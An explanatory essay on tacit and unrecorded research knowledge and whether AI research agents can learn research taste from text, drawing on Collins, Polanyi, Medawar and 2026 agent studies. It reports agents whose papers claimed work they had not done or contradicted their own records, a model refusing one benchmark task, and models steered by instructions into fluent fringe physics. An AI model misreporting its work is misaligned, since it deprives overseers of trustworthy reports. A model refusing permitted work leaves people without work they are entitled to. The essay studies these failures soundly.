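# Tacit and unrecorded research knowledge, and whether AI can learn research taste from text

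## What research judgment is and how it could be missing from text

Research taste is the judgment that guides choices such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, which result to trust and when to stop. Some people use the term only for the choice of problem. The broader sense covers every open-ended research decision that no procedure settles, whether the researcher decides by gut feeling or by reasoning from an explicit theory. Scientists mostly acquire this judgment over years, through their own projects and the advice of people who have more of it. Language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, start instead from text that people have written. Whether that is enough depends on how much of this judgment people have written down and on what a training method can learn from the existing text.

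### Three decisions in one project

Suppose a machine learning team of four has a small computer cluster and three months. It could work on a new network design, a faster training algorithm, or filtering low-quality web pages out of the text used to train small language models. It picks filtering because two members suspect that earlier attempts failed for a reason that no longer holds. In the third week, a model trained on filtered text beats the unfiltered one by four points on a reading test but does no better on any other test. The team must decide whether to pursue that result or distrust it. The filter may work, the test questions may have leaked into the training text, or the random starting weights may have been lucky. By the seventh week, the advantage remains but shrinks each time the team trains a larger model, and the team must decide whether to stop.

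These decisions differ in how soon researchers find out whether they chose well. Repeating a run can show overnight whether a result was luck. It takes longer to find out whether a problem was a good choice, which is one reason people get good at picking experiments sooner than at picking projects.

Implementation know-how, the practical knowledge that makes a known method work, is different from research taste. On this project it means keeping the processors supplied with data, or recognising that a run collapsed because its learning rate rose too quickly. A person can be excellent at all that and still choose dull problems. People often offer evidence about know-how as evidence about taste, so it helps to study the two separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by splitting the work between two AI systems. The model under test acts as a Researcher, which describes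 experiments in words and interprets the reports, while a fixed Coder writes and runs all the code. Two Researchers with the same Coder then differ only in what they try and what they conclude. The design doesn't test the choice of problem, because each task comes with its problem already set.

### What training can extract from text

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next more probable. Training minimises the sum, over the whole text, of −log *p*(next token | all tokens before it). This formula does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A model does learn judgment where that helps it predict the text. For example, knowing what referees object to helps it continue a referee's report. But authors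 usually write up a project once they know how it ended, so the model mostly learns to continue accounts written with hindsight.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples trains a model further on a narrower target, the responses that developers want in given situations. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to research decisions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given the decisions that a project's authors had made so far and trained to produce the next one. On projects outside the training set, the model assigned steadily higher probability to the real next decision, but the quality of its own suggestions, as judged by another model, peaked after three passes through the data.

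Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reference answer. The system produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a person, a second model, or a program that runs the code and measures what happens. Gong and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage that scored each suggestion from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched the researchers' real next step, and the average rose from 1.20 to 1.51. Rewarding decisions that turn out well, rather than those that match what the researchers did, would require someone to run the experiments, and it might take a year to learn whether a choice of problem was good.

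### Forty runs, six in the paper

Over its three months the filtering team makes forty training runs:

- 12 runs compare three filters at four levels of strictness.
- 7 runs are worthless, because a bug fed the model some pages twice.
- 5 runs repeat the four-point result with new random starting weights.
- 10 runs try another idea, showing the model easy pages first, which the team gives up.
- 6 runs compare the winning filter with unfiltered text at three model sizes.

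The paper reports the last six, and every number in it is correct.

A reader cannot tell from the paper which options the team considered. The team also discussed filtering by website but rejected the idea without a single run, so even a complete log of all forty runs would not show it. The paper also leaves out the order of events. It motivates the winning filter with an argument about information content, which the team thought of only in the final week. The team dropped the easy-pages-first idea after ten runs, and a reader can't tell whether the results were bad or slow, or a colleague needed the machines. Of the thirty-four missing runs, the seven with the bug provide no evidence about filtering. The ten on page order might have spared another team a month if they had been published, but researchers seldom publish failed ideas.

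To train a model on this team's judgment, a developer would want a record of perhaps a dozen decisions, each with the situation as it looked at the time, the options, the choice, the reason and the outcome, but the paper includes only one outcome and a tidied-up reason.

### Four ways for knowledge to be absent

The missing pieces are missing for different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

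Some research judgment is knowledge that nobody could put into words. The team found its bug because the most experienced member looked at a plot of the model's error and thought the curve was too smooth, but she could not say what was wrong with it when a colleague asked. Writing more down will not convey this kind of judgment. A human learner needs practice with feedback, and a model would need many such curves, each labeled with a verdict. Training on them might extract a rule that no expert has been able to state.

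People said other parts aloud but never wrote them down. The team dropped the easy-pages-first idea in ten minutes at a whiteboard, and any of the four could have typed the reason in two sentences. Teams can preserve this knowledge by recording the conversation or writing a short note of the options and reasons. They have to write the note before they know the result, because people who know the result tend to remember reasons that fit it. The unexplained feeling about the curve and the whiteboard talk both count as tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge by whether people have merely left it unsaid, hold it in a trained body, or share it as a community.

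Much of this knowledge was written down but kept private. The team's tracking software lists all forty runs with their settings, and its chat channel contains the argument about whether the four points were luck. Such records could become training data if their owner published them, licensed them, or trained a model on them. An AI company could in principle train on its own researchers' chats and trackers, which a developer limited to the public web can't access.

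Some research judgment is public but not marked as judgment. The team put its code online with the full history of changes, which shows that a file for sorting pages by difficulty was added in week four and deleted in week eight. The history doesn't label the deletion as a decision to abandon an idea. Someone has to extract and label such decisions, which is how Gong and colleagues obtained their training data. They started from about 15,000 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, looked for code histories that began well before the paper appeared, and had a language model group the changes into research decisions. That gave them 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. By the end of the recorded history, the researchers had abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%.

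The histories seem to hold something that papers lack. Gong and colleagues had one model distil general advice from nineteen histories and gave it to a second model, which had to guess the next decision in unfamiliar projects. The second model scored 0.29 higher on the 4-point scale than with advice distilled from finished papers, and nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the decisions. Still, only about 4% of the papers had a usable history, and a deleted file shows that an idea was dropped, but not why. The score also measures agreement with the original authors, who may have chosen badly.

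### Where research agents stand in late 2026

Research agents, AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps, now do much of the routine work in some laboratories. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The small share of planning is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, since a plan takes few words and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

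In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two AI agents the central question of a paper that was under submission to NeurIPS but not yet public. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

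Apart from one bug in the agent software that people had to patch, the agents debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments by themselves. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents went wrong on decisions like those in the filtering team's third and seventh weeks. They discarded promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. None of the fifteen rounds of automated self-review resulted in an acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they probably should have started over. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

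A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two questions are a small sample, though, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Team members also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their early conclusions.

Newer results, from October 2026, are more favorable to the agents on tasks where someone else has set the problem and the scoring rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks. On the other seven, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the ratio for an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random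 seed, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented components in the submissions they classified, from either models or experts.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let the agents choose the experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments in batches of five. They ranked each batch before a separate agent tried every experiment. Model auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, so the agents can produce worthwhile proposals, but they did less well at choosing among them. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of batches, against 20% for a random pick. Kanke found no evidence, however, that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Models made all of these judgements, and there was no human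 baseline.

AI agents can produce poor research even when scientists supply the direction. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim, Geng and colleagues (2026) had scientists set 15 unpublished research directions and the conditions for success, and none of 135 papers from nine agents met every condition. An automated judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because a paper claimed work the agent had not done or contradicted the agent's records. These are failures of conduct more than of taste, and they would ruin a well-chosen project too. By contrast, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and carried five of them through to finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

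None of these experiments can show whether the agents' weak choices come from gaps in their training text or from how developers train on it. One view is that people pass on judgment through practice and conversation, and that no archive will contain it. Another is that researchers could write most of it down, but papers report the result and leave out how researchers reached it. A third view, more hopeful for developers, is that the public record already contains the judgment, in what a field accepts, rejects, ranks and cites, and that models only need the right training to extract it. The last is that agents can learn judgment from their own experiments, whatever people have written down.

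## The view that judgment is passed on through practice and conversation

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this view in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a thousand without being able to say how. He held that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example, and he thought scientific research was such an art.

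Polanyi applied the idea to the choice of problem too, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. He was responding to a puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno*: a person who knows what she is looking for has no need to search, and a person who doesn't know would not recognise it if she found it. Polanyi answered that a scientist who sees a good problem already has some sense of the solution, which she can't yet state. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, replied that she doesn't need this sense, because a search can succeed if she has a way to generate candidate solutions and a way to test whether one is right. That reply works better for a mathematical proof, where anyone competent can check the result, than for a team choosing between three projects, where no test can identify the best one in advance.

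Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, built on Polanyi's work. He thought scientists learn their trade less from rules than from exemplars, the worked problems that a field treats as models. A physics student can recite that force equals mass times acceleration long before she sees that a pendulum and a ball rolling down a slope are both cases of it. She learns to see this by working problems until new ones start to resemble old ones. Research taste could develop the same way. A student who has watched her adviser abandon five projects may know when to abandon a sixth without having been taught a rule.

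People who hold this view think papers are useful, but that researchers write them for readers who already share the practice. Someone who has only the papers therefore lacks the practical knowledge needed to use them. If this is right, a model trained on every paper ever published would still lack much of what a good doctoral student picks up in a laboratory.

### A laser that nobody built from the literature

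The best-known evidence comes from Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric discharge through the gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. The TEA laser avoids this by using a pulse too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

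In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories. Several had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded that way. The laboratories learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work and they gave up.

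People with a working laser often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British team found the machining impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American team built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

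Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, also describe how the capacitor that supplied the pulse was mounted. It was about the size of a car battery, and a newcomer working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't give wire lengths, would naturally stand it on the bench and connect it with a long lead. The laser would then fail. Teams with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the top electrode, which kept the lead short. A short lead has low inductance, so it does little to slow a sudden rise in current, and the pulse can be over before an arc forms. A visitor could copy the frame and get a working laser without understanding any of this. Collins and Thorne think that whoever first mounted the capacitor that way probably had inductance in mind, but the arrangement spread as a habit, and the explanation became common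 knowledge only later.

Collins acknowledged that a laboratory might still build the laser from publications, or reinvent it without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced design. Some of the missing knowledge was kept secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and other physicists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Better writing might also have helped. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build the laser from it, but began by telephoning the authors to ask if the tolerances were right. Collins published before the outcome was known.

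This evidence is about implementation know-how. Every laboratory in the study had already decided to build the laser, and Collins did not examine how they made that decision or whether it was a good one.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Another of Collins's cases comes closer to research taste. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists who wanted better mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The longer a mirror material rings when struck, the purer its tone and the less noise it adds at the frequencies where the waves appear. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but before the summer of 1999 nobody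 outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

In 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

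The Glasgow group went on believing Checkhov. Their leader told Collins that they had watched him work and that when he predicted a change would make the reading worse, it did. Checkhov returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Part of what Checkhov taught them was know-how. He hung the crystal in fine silk thread instead of the piano wire the Glasgow group had used. He kept the thread short to make it less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency. He also greased it, sometimes by running it behind his ear. The amount of grease mattered, but nobody could describe the right amount.

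Checkhov also taught the Glasgow physicists when to trust a number. They had been inclined to accept a value of Q once several runs agreed, but he would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed it. His caution made sense because nearly every fault in this experiment lowers the reading, so several matching runs may only mean that the same fault is still there. He made exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. These are judgments about which results to distrust and where to spend effort. The group's choice to persist through months of failure was also a judgment, and it depended on trust they had gained by working beside him.

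Yet some of the knowledge was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues wrote that a fatty film on the thread was important, even suggesting pork fat, and they included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Readers could easily have taken the drawing for a schematic. The book included the facts but did not get across how much they mattered. As a remedy, Collins suggested that experimenters add to their written reports how many months and runs their first success took and how many runs they still need, so that others know how long to persist. Personal contact may not have been the only route to the Russian result, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated it independently.

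### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The three kinds of tacit knowledge that Collins later distinguished each raise a different problem for a model trained on text.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because of secrecy, habit or not knowing what the other person lacks. A model can learn it from text once somebody writes it down, as people eventually did with the short capacitor lead. Until then, a developer would need the laboratory's private notes, or records of enough working and failed lasers for a model to find the pattern itself. Collins and Thorne point out that some of this knowledge will always be unwritten, because researchers keep inventing new practices while they explain the old ones. A model trained on publications would therefore be missing the most knowledge at the frontier, where research taste matters most.

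Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is held in a trained body or brain. Reading about bicycles doesn't teach anyone to balance, and a language model has no body to train, although a robot might learn through practice. Most decisions about what to study don't require manual skill, but some require a trained eye, like that of the researcher on the filtering team who distrusted a smooth error curve. Papers contain few examples for a model to learn this from, because authors rarely publish plots from broken runs.

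Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing which papers in one's field to ignore, belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. This kind matters most for research taste, since a community's shared sense of what is interesting, stale or credible guides much of what its members do. This knowledge also changes as the community does. A text-trained model could learn it only indirectly, from reviews, citations, textbooks and public arguments. Collins and Thorne doubt that this is enough, because they think experts form such judgments in conversation within small groups, long before anything settled appears in print. But they count emails and text messages as conversation once the people involved know each other in person, so some of what they call spoken discourse is already text, though it is private.

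Although these categories came later, the sapphire study suggests that much of the problem was of the easier sort. Collins looked for abilities that people use without knowing how, such as speaking their native language, and found that none seemed to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already had them. The visitors picked up knowledge that others had kept back or overlooked, or that was easier to show than to say.

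### Why physicists ignored a competent-looking paper

Collins and Thorne's main example of collective tacit knowledge comes from a survey Collins published in 2014. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor, who argued that the standard detectors, which send laser light through evacuated tubes, could not detect gravitational waves. One physicist said the paper was professionally done and its author knew how to write a scientific paper, but the group still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins compiled eight reasons for not pursuing it. The right-hand column is about whether a model could find each reason without talking to a physicist.

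| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could a model find it in public records? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly, since citations show what a field reads |
| Something about the style seemed wrong | Perhaps, by comparing accepted and fringe papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, from how rarely the field cites it |
| They had never heard of the author | Yes, from citations and co-authors |
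| They had never come across this article or similar work by the author | Mostly, from citations and publication lists |
| The author had achieved little in science | Mostly, from publications and how others used them |
| The journal and paper drew on a closed circle of authors and citations | Yes, but someone must decide how closed is too closed |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, a cause the field considers dead | Yes, because physicists have written about it at length |

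Collins supplied the first reason himself, and the physicists gave the other seven. Collins and Thorne report no test of whether the paper would fool language models. Their evidence is about how physicists decide, and they infer from the way models get their data that models would struggle.

They allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of its training text, but they don't think physicists would accept this as a substitute. They point out that a simple rule against self-citation might disqualify their own article, which cites Collins many times. They also argue that relying on statistics would rule out every radical idea, because a new idea starts with almost no written support.

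The physicists' own reasons have the same weakness, because a neglected genius would also be an unknown author in an unknown journal. The physicists knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", but they still decided that the paper was not worth their time. The physicist Joe Weber is a better example for Collins and Thorne. He claimed that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than people had believed, and other physicists gave the claim a hearing. Collins and Thorne suggest that a wild idea is more likely to get a hearing when its author has earned the community's respect. A model could find evidence of that respect in Weber's publications and citations, but it would be harder to work out how much patience other physicists should show him because of it.

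Spotting a fringe paper is also one of the easier judgments in science. Research taste more often means choosing between two sensible projects proposed by capable people, and a table of citations and affiliations would help much less with that. Even if AI could learn the eight reasons entirely from public records, we still wouldn't know whether it could learn to make this harder choice from them.

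### Whether models improve because people write more

Collins and Thorne think scientific knowledge starts in conversation, moves into tentative writing and ends as settled text. They expect models to do well with the settled text. When a model correctly answers a question it used to get wrong, they often explain the change by saying that people have since written the answer down or that developers have added it by hand.

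Collins and Thorne illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. In 2023, Colin Fraser changed the puzzle by making the doors of glass, so that the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. Later versions gave the right answer, and Collins and Thorne presume that the models learned it from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that someone added it.

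In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried their own version, in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. All twenty models tested gave the standard advice to switch. They also collected fourteen human replies but set aside four, including two that gave an answer but no explanation. The remaining ten people explained their answers, and all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

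They predict that models will soon handle this version too, because people will have discussed it. But models would also succeed if they had become better at reasoning, so success wouldn't show which explanation is right. A fairer test would compare older and newer models on unpublished puzzles. One of their observations also fits their explanation poorly. Collins tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which they call a puzzle. They also concede that larger models and better training bring real improvements, and limit their claim to one class of apparent gains.

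People who hold this view sometimes also claim that models fail whenever they meet a new kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing. That claim is hard to maintain in late 2026. Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed by other polynomial maps. Someone found the counterexample with the AI model Fable, it became public in July 2026, and a brief calculation confirms it. If the conjecture was still open, the model could hardly have copied the answer from human writing.

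Collins and Thorne could reply that they already expected computers to contribute in what they call "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so fully on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. A mathematical conjecture with a quick check is a similar kind of task. Their argument is stronger where researchers have no agreed test, as when they choose a problem or decide whether a surprising result deserves another month of work. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did make such decisions poorly, but the experiment could not show whether a lack of conversation was the cause.

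### Models told to trust fringe papers

In a separate experiment, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) did give fringe papers to a language model. They set up two custom versions of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts alternatives to mainstream physics. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. They instructed the models to treat these papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

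Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the steered version scored between 0 and 2. The steered answers were fluent, and the non-physicists on the team said they could not have spotted the difference without help.

This is good evidence that someone can turn a model into a persuasive source of bad physics without retraining it, after about ten hours choosing papers for each topic and a few more loading them and writing the instructions. We can infer little from it about the model's own judgment, because the model was instructed not to use any. Judging by the ordinary model's marks, it had learned the mainstream verdict on these settled topics quite well from text. Collins and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the dominance of mainstream writing on technical subjects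 online.

An informal test in the same paper is more relevant. The team told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting each other, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. The finding is impossible because neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed this. None noticed that a black hole that heavy would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to identify.

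A good physicist should have distrusted that result, so the models showed poor research judgment. But this may have little to do with unwritten knowledge, because the mass limit on neutron stars is standard published physics and the models failed to apply it. They may also have written the paper because they were asked to, when they should have questioned the request. The team didn't give physicists the same request, so we don't know how many would have objected.

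### What a network can learn without being told the rule

A neural network may be able to learn a rule that no expert can state. An example from Collins's own laser paper suggests this. He argued that nobody could write out all the rules for using the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same thing in chalk and in print, but a capital *X* may mean something else, and *x* can stand for different numbers in different problems. An attempt at a complete list would become a list of past uses, which would not show a student what to do next. Language models now use *x* competently, having learned from a very large number of past uses.

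Budding (2025) argues for a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, in which a system tacitly knows a rule when the rule is not written anywhere inside it but something in its internal structure plays the rule's part in causing its behavior. Acting as if it followed the rule is not enough. A network that had memorised a hundred separate sentences about the Eiffel Tower might answer questions correctly without having a common mechanism behind the answers.

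Davies set three conditions:

- Inputs and outputs must have meanings that an observer can describe.
- A shared internal mechanism must handle inputs that have related meanings.
- Those inputs must have some common property that engages the mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition, because a network represents the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding proposes relaxing this condition. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

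Budding's evidence comes from an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a stored association so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to differently worded prompts about the tower and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts, which is what we would expect if one mechanism produced all the answers about the tower. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes changed answers they shouldn't have or failed to change ones they should have. Other researchers also found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, so it isn't clear that Meng's team had found where the fact was stored.

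Facts about landmarks are very different from research taste, and Davies uses "tacit" in a different sense from Polanyi and Collins. Davies asks how a system stores a rule, whereas Polanyi and Collins ask what people can say and how they come to know it. Budding's argument weakens the inference from "experts can't state this" to "a network can't learn it", but it doesn't help if the text lacks the examples a network would need.

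Game-playing and theorem-proving systems are a more direct example of unstated judgment in a machine. Chuma and colleagues discuss the line of systems from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. These systems have the two things Simon asked for, a generator of candidates and a test. But which candidates they explore depends on learned weights, and nobody can put the preferences in those weights into words. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the search into the network but has not removed it. If they are right, Polanyi was correct that skilled search involves something unstated, but it doesn't follow that only an apprentice can acquire it.

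### Letting models into the conversation

Collins and Thorne can imagine that, as speech technology improves, a model could one day join a group of gravitational-wave physicists and pick up understanding from their talk. Collins did something similar over 45 years among those physicists. He learned to discuss the field well, but he thinks he still lacked something they had from their earlier training in physics as a whole. By analogy, a model would need the right conversations in a sensible order, and a large collection of recordings might not be enough.

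They also think that adding speech to training data without limits would be dangerous. Expert groups keep out a great deal of nonsense by controlling who takes part in their discussions, and a developer who recorded everyone would lose that protection. These problems are serious, but they are practical ones about access and selection. If a model could learn judgment by listening to the right people, then conversation is a source of data that developers mostly lack, and the fact that it is spoken doesn't prevent a machine from learning from it.

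Some researchers also put tacit knowledge into words as part of their ordinary work. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, compared the classic claims about replication with their fieldwork among psychologists who repeat earlier studies. They too describe unwritten skills and negotiations over what counts as the same experiment or the same result. But they emphasise that replication makes researchers reflect on these matters, including the role of judgment and feeling, and on whether a replication is worth the effort. They say the psychologists come to resemble ethnographers of their own science.

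A member of the research team explains in Trial and Error that this happens because someone who repeats a study has to deal with its smallest details and ask which of them matter and which were merely convenient for the original researchers. The Glasgow physicists had to work out much the same thing about thread, grease and vacuum. Whether knowledge stays tacit or gets written down therefore seems to depend partly on whether anyone has had a reason to ask about it. The questions that replicators send to the original researchers, together with the answers, could also provide training data that finished papers don't.

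## The view that papers leave out the path to the result

People who hold this view think researchers could write down much of their judgment. Researchers often do so in notebooks and early drafts, but they take it out when they turn the work into a paper.

The classic statement of this view is a BBC talk by the biologist Peter Medawar, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). Medawar thought the paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not that scientists reported false facts. In a typical biology paper, the author gave the results without comment and considered whether they meant anything only in the discussion, as if she had gathered facts with no idea what she was looking for. Medawar thought nobody works like this. Scientists begin with an expectation, which determines what observations seem relevant, what methods they choose and what experiments they run. If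 a paper conceals the expectation, readers can't see why the author made these choices.

Medawar proposed putting the discussion first. Readers would then know what the author expected, but not how she came to expect it or what else she considered. He doubted that anyone could give rules for forming hypotheses. He said they arise by guesswork or inspiration, and he quoted the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell: "An art of discovery is not possible." So Medawar was less hopeful about recording the whole path than some people who now cite him.

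Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date the talk to 1963 and observe that journals still mostly publish the sanitised version. Imperial College London's *How should we teach the fact that science is messy?* (2014) says that students therefore rarely see the mess and failure of real research. *Fifty-Five Years of Research on B, C and D in Escherichia coli* quotes the geneticist George Beadle, who blamed the tidying on modesty, reluctance to tell the whole truth and a wish to protect other people.

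### What authors change

Medawar left it to later speakers to present the evidence. Over the next few decades, several historians and sociologists compared papers with what had happened in the laboratory.

Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists who studied how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), they compared the interviews with the biochemists' papers. One paper began with the long-held assumption that the cell spends its energy on forming a chemical bond in ATP, then cited recent results from several laboratories that suggested a different use for the energy. But one of the researchers said in his interview that a colleague had pulled him out of a seminar, very excited, and explained the new idea in about thirty seconds. He accepted it at once because it explained a dozen or more published results that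 had puzzled him. They then designed experiments to test it.

The paper left out the colleague and the excitement, which a reader can do without. It also presented a sudden idea as a conclusion that the results had suggested. A student would probably learn most from the researcher's private list of puzzles, because it shows how he could recognise a good idea in half a minute.

Karin Knorr-Cetina followed scientists working on plant proteins at a Californian research centre, and compared the first draft of one of their papers with the published version. In *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981), she reported that the scientists had deleted statements, made confident claims more tentative, and changed the order of statements. The published introduction started with a general need and then presented a method that would meet it. In the laboratory, the method had come first, and it appealed to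 the scientists partly for local reasons, such as what equipment they could use.

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described a slower change in *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's nearly two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute. A new claim first appears with details of who proposed it, the evidence for it and the doubts about it. As other scientists repeat the claim, they drop these details one by one until it reads as a plain fact. If a model were trained on the whole literature, its training data would therefore contain an accepted conclusion much more often than the reasons people once had for doubting it.

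The historian Frederic Holmes used laboratory notebooks to reconstruct, almost day by day, how Hans Krebs discovered the cycle of reactions by which the liver makes urea. Krebs's student found that a substance called ornithine greatly sped up the process. Krebs then pursued other explanations, including the idea that ornithine was supplying its own nitrogen for the urea, and it took him months to see that the liver regenerates ornithine and uses it again. Holmes also studied the chemist Lavoisier's drafts and found that some of Lavoisier's ideas took shape while he was writing. Writing a paper is therefore sometimes part of the discovery, and its drafts may preserve reasoning that never reached a notebook.

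These are case studies, mostly from biology and chemistry, so they don't establish how often authors make such changes. But they show that the missing reasons could be put into words, since the scientists gave them in interviews or had already written them down.

### Hypotheses written after the results

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing for presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them. The psychologist Daryl Bem had taught something close to this in a 1987 guide for students, where he wrote that you can write either the article you planned or the one that makes most sense now that you have seen the results, and that the second is the right one. When Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed about 2,000 American psychologists in 2012, 27% admitted reporting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted.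 The figure was 35% among those who had an incentive to tell the truth.

In machine learning, authors may present a method as the consequence of a mathematical principle when they chose it because it worked. A documented case close to this is S4, a network for very long sequences that Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021. S4 keeps a running summary of its input so far, and a matrix governs how the summary changes at each step. The matrix came from an earlier theory about how best to compress past input. In 2022, Gu and other colleagues wrote that the matrix had been derived for a different kind of system, whose update rule changes over time. They said its use in S4 "had no known mathematical interpretation" and then supplied one.

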